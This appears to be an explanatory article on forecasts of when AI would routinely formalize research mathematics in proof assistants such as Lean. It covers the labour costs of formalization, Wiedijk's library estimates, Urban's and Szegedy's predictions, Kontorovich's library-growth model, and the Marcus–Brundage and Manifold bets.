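# Forecasts of when AI would routinely formalize research mathematics, and what they mean for AI strategy

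## What is formalization, and what would make it routine?

Formalization is the rewriting of mathematics, including its definitions, theorem statements and proofs, in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Mathematicians normally write proofs for one another and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that in practice a computer has to check them. Until about 2025, people wrote nearly all formal proofs by hand. When an AI system writes them from a human-written source, the process is called autoformalization. Mathematicians, AI researchers and forecasters have tried to predict when AI would do this routinely for research papers, and some people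 hoped that strong formal mathematics would help make advanced AI safer.

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq (until recently Coq), HOL Light and Mizar, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean's main community library, Mathlib, dates from 2017, and by Hales's count it now has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone proving something new in Lean can cite these theorems, much as a paper cites a textbook.

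To use Lean, a mathematician writes a statement in its formal language and then builds a proof of it. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains that a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a variable meant to hold a whole number really holds one. Few people write these expressions directly. Instead, the user enters commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler goals, until none are left.

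Tactics can be elaborate programs, which tend to have bugs, so Lean is designed not to rely on tactics being correct. Every tactic has to produce an expression, which a small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects by the rules. According to Lean's *Language Reference*, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

### The square root of 2 in Lean

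The usual example is the proof that √2 is irrational. Wiedijk's *The Seventeen Provers of the World* collects versions of it from seventeen proof assistants. On paper, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose √2 = n/m in lowest terms. Squaring gives 2m² = n², so n is even. Write n = 2k. Then 2m² = 4k², so m² = 2k² and m is even too. But then 2 divides both n and m, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms.

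That argument skips a step at "so n is even". The equation shows only that n² is even. Concluding that n is even takes a further fact, which depends on 2 being prime. For instance, 4 divides 6² = 36 but does not divide 6. A human reader supplies this step without noticing. In the Lean proof in *My First Lean 4 Proof the Irrationality of Sqrt 2* (2026), the step is a separate lemma that cites Mathlib's theorem that a prime dividing a power also divides the base, and the fact that 2 is prime. One tactic also has to expand (2k)² into 4k² before another can finish the arithmetic, and the last line includes a proof that 2 is greater than 1. In the tutorial, deleting the lines that show m is even and jumping to the contradiction made Lean return an error, because the final line referred to a fact that was not there.

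The statement that Lean accepted is this:

`¬ ∃ m n : ℕ, 2 * m ^ 2 = n ^ 2 ∧ Nat.Coprime m n`

In words, no natural numbers m and n without a common factor satisfy 2m² = n². The statement involves no square roots, rational numbers or real numbers. Any mathematician can see that the irrationality of √2 follows, but proving this formally takes extra work. *Number Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, points out that even going from a fraction of integers to a fraction of natural numbers takes some effort, although it is "mathematically obvious". Some of the systems in Wiedijk's collection had no real numbers, and for those the contributors formalized only a lemma of this kind.

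Whether a formal statement says what the original theorem says is the question of statement fidelity. The kernel cannot settle it, because the kernel only compares a proof with the formal statement. For √2 a glance is enough. A research theorem is harder: its formal statement may be a single line that rests on a tall stack of definitions, and a mistake in any one of them could change what the line means. Somebody has to read them. (There are other ways for a checked proof to mislead, some of them deliberate.)

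### Statements, known proofs and new proofs

Predictions that AI will "formalize mathematics" often fail to distinguish three tasks. The first is translating a statement, such as "√2 is irrational", into Lean. The second is translating a known proof, such as the few lines above. The third is finding a proof that nobody has written down yet.

These tasks differ in what the system has to work from. A system translating a known proof has that proof as a guide and the kernel as a check, while a system looking for a new proof has only the kernel. Translating a statement is often the easiest task, but the kernel helps least there, because Lean will accept a grammatical statement of the wrong theorem. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "theorem proving" for generating a formal proof from a formal statement and "autoformalization" for translating informal mathematics into formal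 mathematics.

Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, reached silver-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It mainly had to find proofs for problems a few lines long, so we can't infer much about how it would have handled a sixty-page paper in algebraic geometry. The AI-written formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 was a work of translation, since mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s.

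In practice, translators also find some of the arguments themselves. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. One part of the published proof relied on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize, so the team found a more direct argument for the same claim.

More often, the formalizer has to fill gaps. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, list what mathematicians usually leave out of papers. An author cites "the proof of Lemma X" because the proof shows more than the lemma states. A whole community assumes that all rings are commutative without writing it down. Authors check a lemma's main assumptions before applying it, but not that some number is positive or some map is continuous. The meanings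 of words also change. In one older book, a "smooth" function means one with a continuous first derivative, while a modern reader would expect derivatives of every order. The formalizer has to resolve each of these, and sometimes can do so only by asking the author.

Citations also make formalization harder. A paper can use a deep theorem from 1975 in half a sentence. In Lean, that theorem has to be in the library already, or someone has to formalize it or leave it as an assumption. Leaving it as an assumption makes the check less valuable because, as Lee notes, it establishes the result only relative to the assumptions used.

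The experience of the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein shows how much this matters. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025), he reports spending a few weeks per paper on formal proofs for four of his own papers. For two other recent papers, the libraries lacked the background, and he estimates that supplying it would take a few months per paper. He already understood every proof in all six papers.

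### Length and labour before AI

The traditional measure of the extra detail is length. N. G. de Bruijn, writing about the early proof-checking project Automath, observed that a formal text was longer than the meticulous mathematics it translated by a constant ratio, "something like 10 or 20". Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, made this into something one can measure:

de Bruijn factor = size of the formal text ÷ size of the original text

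He preferred to compress both files first, so that long variable names and blank space would add little to their size. Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic is 42 kilobytes compressed and its Automath translation is 155, a factor of 3.7. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2020), one contributor compared two versions of a short proof and got 1,159 bytes for the informal version and 5,931 for the Lean version, a factor of about 5.

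These numbers are surprisingly low, and there are two reasons not to rely on them. The measurements on Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* range from 0.44 to 8.8, mostly close to four, which he attributes to people's tendency to pick texts that suit their system. The factor also leaves out background material. Mario Carneiro, who co-founded Mathlib, advised in the Zulip Chat Archive discussion against counting supporting library material unless the original text contains it too. A factor of 4 or 5 therefore describes a translation whose background material was already in the library.

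The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the labour it took. One of Bernstein's papers has 9,951 lines of formal proof, which took only weeks. He also quotes two older estimates of time. In 2008, Thomas Hales gave the standard figure as one week per printed page of textbook mathematics. Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote in 2014 that an expert in ideal circumstances could formalize half a page to a page in a long day. At Hales's rate, a forty-page paper would take forty weeks, and probably longer because research papers are usually terser than textbooks. The largest projects took far more work. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, says it took about 20 work-years.

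The best-known example for Lean is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. In July 2019 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, working mostly in his head, proved a theorem at the core of his programme with Dustin Clausen to rebuild the foundations of topology. He was not certain the proof was right, and on December 5, 2020 he publicly challenged the Lean community to formalize it, saying the theorem might be his most important to date.

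Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reports that Johan Commelin, who had several years of experience with Lean, wrote the target statement, split the proof into pieces and posted them on the community's discussion board. Volunteers took the pieces that fitted their expertise. Bhavik Mehta, then a graduate student, spent a week on a single lemma. Scholze answered questions on the board throughout. By the end of May 2021, the group had verified the part of the proof that he had doubted most.

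The rest took another year. The theorem says that certain algebraic objects, known as Ext groups, are zero, and Mathlib did not yet have the tools to define them. According to the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update, contributors had to build the theory of derived functors just to state the result, and one lemma they needed was not in the literature. They finished on July 14, 2022, nineteen months after the challenge. Commelin (2022), in *blogpost*, drafted an announcement for the project that credits eighteen people with the formalization, besides Scholze and those who gave technical help. In the same discussion, Ben Toner counted 90,967 lines of code, with 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions. A reader who wants to know what was proved still has to understand the definitions behind the final statement, which the community later explained in *Definitions in the liquid tensor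 experiment*.

The volunteers had the paper's author available to explain it, and much of what they wrote was general background that Mathlib lacked. Both facts matter for any comparison with AI. After the first milestone, Scholze told Quanta Magazine that it was now "sensible in principle to formalize whatever you want in Lean". That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that formalization is routine.

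### Four readings of "routine"

People can mean at least four different things by "routine", and a forecast that comes true under one meaning can be false under another.

Coverage is the share of arbitrary papers that the system formalizes successfully. Announcing a famous theorem doesn't measure coverage, because the team chose that theorem and may have tried others without announcing them. A fair test would draw papers at random from the journals and count how many the system formalizes with a complete proof and a faithful statement. Bernstein is unusual in giving a denominator even for his own work, reporting four papers with formal proofs and two without.

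Cost means the money and time, including human hours, that formalizing each paper takes. There is no natural threshold. Bernstein considers a few weeks acceptable for papers whose other parts took about three months each. A stricter standard would require the formal proof to be ready before a journal's referees spend time looking for errors, since saving them that time is one of his main reasons for wanting formal proofs.

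Judged by access, formalization is routine when a mathematician who has never written Lean can hand over a paper and get back a formalization they can trust. Commelin was an experienced Lean user with the right mathematical background, and there were never many such people. Statement fidelity makes broader access harder than it looks, because someone who can't read the formal statement can't easily tell whether it matches the one in the paper.

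The last reading is reuse, meaning that other people can build on the code. Lee gives the example of a combinatorics theorem, formalized by Terence Tao and others, that contains a bound with the exponent 12. When someone later improved the exponent to 11, updating the formal proof was apparently fairly easy. Reusable code makes the next paper less work to formalize, which code that proves its theorem doesn't always do.

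In the following invented case, formalization is routine on some readings and not on others. Suppose a company draws 100 papers at random from last year's journals, and its system returns complete, faithful formal proofs for 88 of them, each within two days and for about $1,000, salaries included. On coverage and cost, most people would call that routine. But a Lean specialist on the company's staff spends an afternoon on every paper, fixing the main definitions and reading the final statement, so a topologist with no such colleague cannot get the same result. The code is also hard to build on, because each proof has its own definition of a manifold, and a theorem from one paper cannot be applied in another, even when the second paper cites the first. Someone who had predicted that AI would "routinely formalize research papers" by that year could fairly claim to have been right, and the topologist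 could just as fairly disagree.

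## When did mathematicians and AI researchers expect it, and why?

For about twenty years after 1994, most people who predicted routine formalization expected other people to do the work. They asked how large a library mathematicians would need before formalizing became worth the trouble, and how many years of labour it would take to build. From about 2013, a few researchers in automated reasoning extrapolated instead from the share of theorems that computers could already prove unaided. Later, some mathematicians reasoned by analogy with chess. Their predicted dates range from 2026 to the 2050s, partly because forecasters disagreed about AI and partly because they were predicting different things.

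### Libraries and labour

The best-known early plan was *The QED Manifesto* (1994), whose anonymous authors proposed to build "a computer system that effectively represents all important mathematical knowledge and techniques", with every proof in strictly formal terms. Some of them complained that the "enticing lure" of AI had distracted people who could have contributed. About thirty researchers came to the project's first workshop, and Argonne National Laboratory reported that virtually all of them agreed the idea was worth pursuing.

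Around 2002, Wiedijk, in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, put a price on it. He started from a guess about what makes formalization routine: once the library is powerful enough, people will simply start doing it. The library would not need to hold everything, just as the World Wide Web took off by being good enough rather than perfect. It would need whatever working mathematicians take for granted, and as an approximation Wiedijk used the undergraduate curriculum. This was almost identical at the six Dutch universities that taught mathematics, and it had twelve subjects. Then he multiplied:

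12 subjects × 400 textbook pages × 3 kilobytes per page × 4 (the de Bruijn factor) × 2.5/1,024 person-years per kilobyte ≈ 140 person-years

The labour rate came from two projects. A team in Nijmegen had spent about three person-years on a megabyte of formal text, and contributors to the Mizar library had needed about two person-years per megabyte, counting later revisions. Hales's figure of one week per textbook page gives a similar estimate, since 4,800 pages would take 4,800 weeks, or roughly a hundred working years.

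Wiedijk meant the estimate to discourage small groups from trying this alone. It is an amount of work, so the finish date depends on how many people join. Ten people would need fourteen years, and if nobody signed up the library would never exist. He also gave a reason to think the estimate was too low. A textbook on complex variables may spend only a few lines on the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The Mizar group had been formalizing that theorem since 1992 and had spent about four person-years on it without finishing.

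By 2007 too few people had joined the QED effort. Wiedijk's *The QED manifesto revisited* attributed this mainly to how little formalizers gained from their hard work. They ended up with files that had no further use, and the ordinary proof was already beautiful and understandable. Formal proofs also looked like program code, which most mathematicians don't enjoy reading. The software had gaps too. Wiedijk listed four statements that he expected most mathematicians to find unproblematic, including "Every field has an algebraic closure", and argued that none of the leading proof assistants could express all four well.

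Learning the software was still a barrier much later. Alper (2025) found Lean "extremely finicky", hard even to install and immensely time-consuming, and realized he wasn't going to learn it on his own.

Wiedijk was still optimistic. He expected that "at some point in the future people will formalize most of their proofs routinely", and sooner than people then thought. He also reported an informal poll by his colleague Henk Barendregt, who liked to ask people when the future the manifesto described would arrive. The answers ranged from "it already is here!" to about fifty years (2057), and people with more experience of formalization were more pessimistic.

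Wiedijk thought the vision would come true only if a small, focused team started a project, someone built a better proof assistant, and many contributors wrote a well-organized library. None of these steps involves a machine that writes the proofs. His earlier note had allowed that better software might one day let a person produce far more formal text, but he did not base his estimate on that.

### Trends in proving ability

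Josef Urban, a postdoctoral researcher at the same university, did build his forecasts on it. He worked on automated provers, programs that search for proofs of formal statements without human help. Much of the difficulty is predicting which of the thousands of theorems in a library are relevant. Urban's systems learned to do this from earlier proofs, and each proof they found became training material for the next round.

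In *Josef Urban on Machine Learning and Automated Reasoning* (Muehlhauser 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, asked Urban what to expect over the next twenty years. Urban replied that AI predictions usually come true but "often take longer than expected". The first of his two predictions was that "deep automated semantic understanding" of most mathematical textbooks was "quite reachable within 20 years". Three shortages had held it back: paired formal and informal texts to learn from, formal background knowledge, and provers strong enough to fill the gaps that authors leave. He thought all three shortages had eased a lot.

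Urban's second prediction, which he called "concrete and refutable", was that in twenty years automated methods would prove 80% of the lemmas in each of two libraries, Mizar and Flyspeck, Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. This assumed the same hardware and the same versions of the libraries. When he made the prediction, automated methods could prove 40% of the lemmas in Mizar and 47% of those in Flyspeck.

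In a 2014 talk in Paris, *Inductive and Deductive AI over Large Formal Libraries*, Urban offered to bet on both predictions, under the heading "putting money where my mouth is". The proving bet kept the same terms and falls due in 2034. The reading bet was weaker than the prediction in the interview, which had covered most textbooks, including their proofs, within twenty years. He now bet that by 2039, twenty-five years out, computers would parse half of the main statements in master's-level textbooks and get their formal meaning right, and he left out the proofs.

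The proving bet looks like a straight line through two points. Automated provers could handle about 14% of Mizar's theorems in Urban's first experiments in 2003, and about 40% in 2014. That is a gain of roughly 2.4 percentage points a year, which would reach 80% in about 2031. Three years of slack is not much, because the easy theorems go first. So far, though, progress had not slowed. Rute (2024), in *Percentage of Mizar theorems solved*, posted a reply in which Urban gave the next point: 58.4% by 2021, with seven minutes of processor time per theorem. (Urban's group also announced 75%, and later 80%, but those totals had no overall time limit and included proofs for which a person had picked out the relevant earlier theorems.)

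In *Talk on Formal Verification*, a mailing-list exchange with the logician Harvey Friedman, Urban (2016) called one of his bets on automated proving "just a wild guess" based on what the methods could do and how quickly they had improved. Friedman then asked when a machine with the whole university curriculum in its library would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, given only its statement. Urban left that sort of prediction to "the Singularity crowd".

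The two 2014 bets cover less than routine formalization. One concerns short proofs of statements that somebody has already formalized, with the right library in place, and the other concerns statements without their proofs. A system could win both bets for Urban and still fail to formalize a forty-page paper.

In 2018 his group trained neural networks to translate informal mathematics into formal mathematics, and the results were good enough that he began to expect usable autoformalization much sooner than 2039.

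Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist at Google, predicted in 2019 that within a decade a computer system would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems. The New York Times reported in July 2023 that he had since brought the date forward to 2026.

Szegedy gave his argument in a 2020 paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*. A program can learn Go by playing against itself, because its opponent improves as it does. Mathematics has no such opponent, and a program that makes up its own theorems will mostly make up dull ones. The published literature contains a huge number of interesting theorems, but they are in ordinary language, and the formal libraries were small. Szegedy therefore proposed training a translator and a prover together. The translator produces rough formal versions of published statements, and the prover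 tries to prove them. Both then train on the successful proofs, so they can move on to harder texts. He thought a system that progressed far enough in this way would learn to reason in general and would also be useful for writing software.

This is close to Urban's feedback loop, with neural networks doing the reading. Its weak point is ensuring that the formal statement matches the original theorem, since a mistranslated theorem can also be provable, and is sometimes easier to prove.

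On this plan, formalization comes before superhuman mathematics or along with it. Szegedy's date of 2026 for superhuman mathematics therefore implies formalization by 2026 at the latest, although he had not been asked to predict formalization. He has since said explicitly that models would become better than people at formalizing proofs and soon afterwards would create proofs from scratch.

Urban (2026) also suggested 2026, but for different reasons. That January, he wrote in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* that it was "quite possible" that during the year "we will get most of (reasonably written) math textbooks and papers autoformalized", though his next sentence begins "Or perhaps not".

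This time Urban argued mainly from price. In two weeks, a commercial coding agent had written about 130,000 lines of formal topology from a standard textbook, on a subscription that cost him about $100 for that period. A script prompted the agent repeatedly with the same short instruction. The file was nearly 8 megabytes, and at Wiedijk's rate one person would have needed almost twenty years to write that much formal text. Urban had also used Megalodon, a proof assistant few people know, so the model could not have seen many examples in training.

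That comparison overstates the useful output, and the computing may have cost well above what Urban paid. On one theorem alone, the agent wrote about 6,000 lines that were no use in the final proof. Urban paid $100, but a tool he used to price the model calls showed running totals of over $2,500, and he wondered what business policy could explain the difference.

The step from textbooks to papers is also larger than his sentence suggests. Even with this textbook, James Munkres's *Topology*, the agent lost almost four hours because the proof of a theorem in section 35 relies on facts about convergence, and the book defines some of the notions involved only in section 43. In a research paper, the missing material may be in another paper, or not in any library. By April 2026 Urban and his co-authors had finished formalizing the same book in a second proof assistant. *Munkres' General Topology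 Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) repeats the forecast and counts the result as evidence for it, which is fair for textbooks.

### Analogies with games

The research group Epoch AI interviewed three Fields Medalists, Terence Tao, Richard Borcherds and Timothy Gowers, and the olympiad expert Evan Chen, probably in late 2024. Borcherds thought that AI was "pretty close to being able to formalize an awful lot of human mathematics", but gave no year. Tao expected AI to be useful for formalizing within about five years, so by around 2029. He pictured himself explaining a proof to an AI assistant that would help formalize it. On most readings of "routine", a system that needs a mathematician to explain the proof wouldn't count, so Tao may have been forecasting something easier.

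Tao's other predictions with specific dates are similar. In a 2023 essay for Microsoft, he expected that AI in 2026, if used properly and combined with tools such as formal proof verifiers, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". In 2024 he told Scientific American that AI would become useful to mathematicians in about three years. Each time he was describing a collaborator, and he did not say that AI would formalize papers by itself.

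Borcherds expected AI to overtake humans at mathematical research not in the next year but almost certainly in the next hundred, and concluded, "So I'll go for about ten years or so." He based this on chess. Twenty or thirty years earlier, strong players had told him that computers would never understand some things about chess and that the programs would soon hit a wall, which they never did. He therefore gives little weight to mathematicians who now say the same about their own subject.

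The chess story is a good answer to the claim that machines lack some necessary kind of understanding. It is a poor source of dates. (Ten happens to be the geometric mean of one and a hundred, and the argument doesn't support much more precision than that.)

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) loosely rated an elite high-school competitor at 2300, a new PhD at 2500 and the giants of mathematics at 2800. He asked why AI, if it had reached 2300, shouldn't go on to 2800. But a chess program needs only the rules and the position, while a program that formalizes papers also depends on what is already in the formal library.

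### Missing definitions

In September 2025 Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, could not state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them. Mathlib then had roughly two million lines, or about 80 megabytes at 40 characters a line, while Wiedijk's good-enough library would have come to about 56 megabytes. The two aren't strictly comparable, since Mathlib was not a systematic translation of twelve textbooks. Still, Wiedijk seems to have underestimated how large a library would be good enough. One on that scale lets people formalize undergraduate mathematics comfortably, but a researcher needs a great deal more.

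In October 2025, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London also pointed to missing definitions, and he had doubts about his own five-year plan to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The accepted proof fills about 130 pages over two papers, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. At a page a week, one person would need two and a half years to formalize those pages. Buzzard had planned on five years with collaborators just to reduce the theorem to results known by the end of the 1980s. Most of the work is in formalizing the background mathematics that the proof assumes.

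A missing definition is a worse problem than a missing theorem. A formalizer can assume a missing theorem and carry on, but can't write a statement that depends on a missing definition. An AI system can write the definition itself, but the kernel can't check whether it is the right one.

Labour also remained a reason for doubt. In slides that the Topos Institute (2026) published in February 2026, the speaker admired the collaborative formalization of a 2023 theorem by Gowers, Tao and two others, but called the labour of repeating such efforts across the literature "prohibitive". The speaker thought AI had made amazing progress in 2025, but people were still checking and correcting the translations and spelling out the proofs by hand. A month earlier, Urban had reported his $100 topology formalization. The two assessments differ partly because Urban was counting mainly the price of the model,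 while the speaker was counting human effort.

### Can formal libraries catch up?

Kontorovich turned the library problem into an argument about growth. Suppose that the body of mathematics, M, grows exponentially at a rate δ, and the formal library, L, grows exponentially at a rate ε:

M(t) = M₀ exp(δt)  and  L(t) = L₀ exp(εt)

The library catches up when the two are equal. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives the time this takes:

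T = ln(M₀/L₀) / (ε − δ)

If ε is smaller than δ, the library falls further behind every year and formalization will, in Kontorovich's words, "never catch up". As far as he could tell, ε was smaller than δ in 2025.

As an invented example, suppose mathematics is 1,000 times the size of the library and grows 4% a year (δ = 0.04).

| Library growth rate ε | Roughly | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
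| 0.03 | 3% a year | never |
| 0.05 | 5% a year | 691 |
| 0.10 | 10% a year | 115 |
| 0.20 | 22% a year | 43 |
| 0.70 | doubling every year | 10 |
| 2.30 | tenfold every year | 3 |

If ε stays at 0.03 for ten years before AI raises it to 0.70, the ratio of mathematics to library grows from 1,000 to about 1,105 in the meantime. The library then needs 10.6 years to catch up, compared with 10.5 if the ratio had stayed at 1,000. Waiting ten years for the jump therefore delays catching up by about 10.1 years. In this model, the catch-up date depends on when ε jumps and how far, and hardly at all on the library's growth before the jump.

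Kontorovich reached much the same conclusion. He wanted AI agents to break proofs into small steps, translate the steps into Lean and prove them, with a mathematician helping wherever that would be faster. The growth argument is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts that rely on volunteers, but it barely weakens a forecast like Urban's for 2026, which already assumes the jump.

There is also reason to doubt that δ was ever larger than ε. Kontorovich put Mathlib at roughly 2 million lines in September 2025, and Hales counted 2.5 million in 2026. These rounded figures suggest growth of about 20% a year, and it would be surprising if human mathematicians had been expanding the literature that fast. Kontorovich may have noticed a difference in absolute amounts rather than in growth rates. With the invented numbers above and ε at 0.20, mathematics adds about 40 times the library's size in the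 first year, while the library adds about a fifth of its own size. The absolute gap widens for 33 years, making it look as if the library will never catch up, and then closes within the next ten.

The library also doesn't have to contain everything. Wiedijk's point about what mathematicians take for granted applies here, because formalizing new papers requires only the part of mathematics they use. If that is a tenth of the total, the wait drops from 43 years to 29 at ε = 0.20 but by only one year at ε = 2.30, so the size of the gap matters less the faster AI makes the library grow.

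AI could also raise δ. Kontorovich imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 to find the bad one, and he would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. If AI adds a large number of informal papers to the literature, ε has to rise further to keep up. If it writes its proofs in Lean from the start, they add to both M and L.

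### Forecasts about new proofs

Some of the best-known predictions about AI and mathematics, including Szegedy's original forecast and Borcherds's ten-year one, are about discovering proofs that nobody has found yet. Tao was more doubtful. He told Epoch AI that he did not expect AI to do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, though he agreed that full automation might be possible within a decade with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

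Such forecasts can come true without any progress in formalization. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and connected it with the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had predicted. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map is reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Alpöge's counterexample, which came out of work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Buzzard found the result "very exciting". Ordinary software can do the algebra needed to check it, without a library of formal mathematics.

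In March 2025, the number theorist Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto offered three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write math papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. In early 2026 he wrote that he now expected to lose. Litt will judge the papers' quality himself, and the bet does not require AI to formalize them.

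## What did bettors, forecasting platforms and surveys predict?

Litt's bet is about papers that AI writes rather than formalization. The best-known bet on formalization is based on a sentence from 2022, and users of two forecasting platforms have been estimating the probability of versions of that sentence ever since.

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible and resourceful as a person, by 2029. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and "take arbitrary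 proofs from the mathematical literature" in ordinary language and convert them into "a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification". Musk would win if AI could do any three. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, so a prover that could do nothing else would not help Musk.

Marcus had adapted the list from a text that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written for someone working with Metaculus, a platform where people submit probabilities and are scored on accuracy. By mid-June Matthew Barnett had turned all five items into Metaculus questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) reported that the forecasts there favoured Musk's side. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that the pool had grown to that amount after the writer Vivek Wadhwa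 matched Marcus's offer and others joined in. Musk had not replied.

Marcus doubted Musk partly because deep learning does well where there are plenty of examples and struggles with unusual cases, which was one of his main reasons. As an example, he mentioned a Tesla, summoned by remote control, that had hit a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport. He did not apply this argument to mathematics, but it applies there too. Papers are full of notation and constructions that appear nowhere else, so a system could formalize the typical proof and still fail on an arbitrary one. "Arbitrary" is therefore the most important word in the sentence, but it is also the vaguest, since it could mean every proof, most proofs, or a proof picked at random.

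### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They dropped Marcus's cooking task to keep robotics out of the bet, kept his other four, and added six new ones, covering obituaries and short biographies, unfamiliar video games, legal briefs, Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

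If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At these 10:1 odds the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Brundage and Marcus have also each promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the winner picks the charity for all $22,000. Marcus still needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even. The odds are therefore good evidence of Brundage's confidence but not of what Marcus believes, as both point out.

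Formalization could easily decide the bet. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as ones that might be expected of ordinary adults, two as work for experts, and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. Judging by the order of the list, formalization is in the last group, with the books, screenplays and discoveries. If AI manages the six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the remaining four. He would then need only one of the books, screenplays and discoveries if AI can formalize proofs, and two if it can't. If each of those three had an independent 30% chance, a number invented for illustration, success at formalization would raise his chance of winning from 22% to 66%.

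Metaculus forecasters were much less confident that Brundage would win than he was. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. The same page showed a 90% chance that arbitrary proofs would be formalized before 2030. If the chance of success were equal in each remaining year, that would imply about a 75% chance by the end of 2027. This is probably too high, since progress might come late in the period. Still, most of the doubt about Brundage seems to have come from the other tasks.

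Marcus and Brundage did not want a task to count as a failure just because nobody had attempted it, so the bet is about what is technically feasible with modest resources. They suggest a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. If the limit covers the whole mathematics task, which now consists of twenty papers, it allows $50,000 of computing and half a person-week per paper. At Hales's old rate of a week per page, a forty-page paper would take eighty times that much labour. If the limit applies to each paper, AI could pass while spending $1 million per paper, which few people would call routine.

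The figure of twenty papers comes from an amendment. Litt raised concerns about the structure of the mathematics task and discussed it with Davis, who had originally framed it. Marcus and Brundage then softened it in a footnote. They don't record Litt's exact objection, but the changes suggest that the original task was both too hard and too vague. A paper now qualifies only if the theorems and definitions it quotes are already in formal libraries, or can be traced back to them by reading at most N additional pages in other papers. The AI must successfully formalize all twenty such papers, which come from different areas of mathematics, and the judges have the final say.

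Marcus and Brundage left N to be announced. Nine months later, Kontorovich could not state most of the theorems that interested him in Lean, so with N = 0 the test would have excluded much of number theory. A large N would let in papers whose background is itself a big formalization project. The condition is fair to the AI, since a missing library isn't a failure to read the paper, but it makes the test a poor measure of coverage. If only one paper in five qualified, a system could score 20 out of 20 and still be unable to formalize most of the literature.

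### Twenty out of twenty

If a system succeeds on each paper independently with probability p, its chance of succeeding on all twenty is p²⁰. To have even odds of passing, it needs a p of about 0.966, which means failing on about one paper in 29.

A question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a different threshold. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* quotes Marcus's sentence, but the market's author will accept an AI that can formalize at least 75% of the proofs that appear in 2029 in the mathematics categories of arXiv, the server where mathematicians post their papers. One could test this roughly by drawing twenty papers and requiring fifteen successes. The two rules give very different results for the same system:

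| Chance of success with each paper (p) | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 15 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 62% |
| 0.88 | 8% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 36% | over 99% |
| 0.966 | 50% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 82% | over 99% |

The hypothetical company that formalized 88 out of 100 papers would be well above Manifold's threshold, but Brundage would probably still lose the mathematics task in his bet.

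The formula assumes that every paper has the same p and that the outcomes are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. Papers from different areas will differ in difficulty, which makes a perfect score less likely than the formula implies. If nineteen papers have p = 0.99 and one, from an area that the libraries cover badly, has p = 0.50, the average is 0.9655. The formula gives a 50% chance of passing for that average, but the real chance is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.50, or about 41%.

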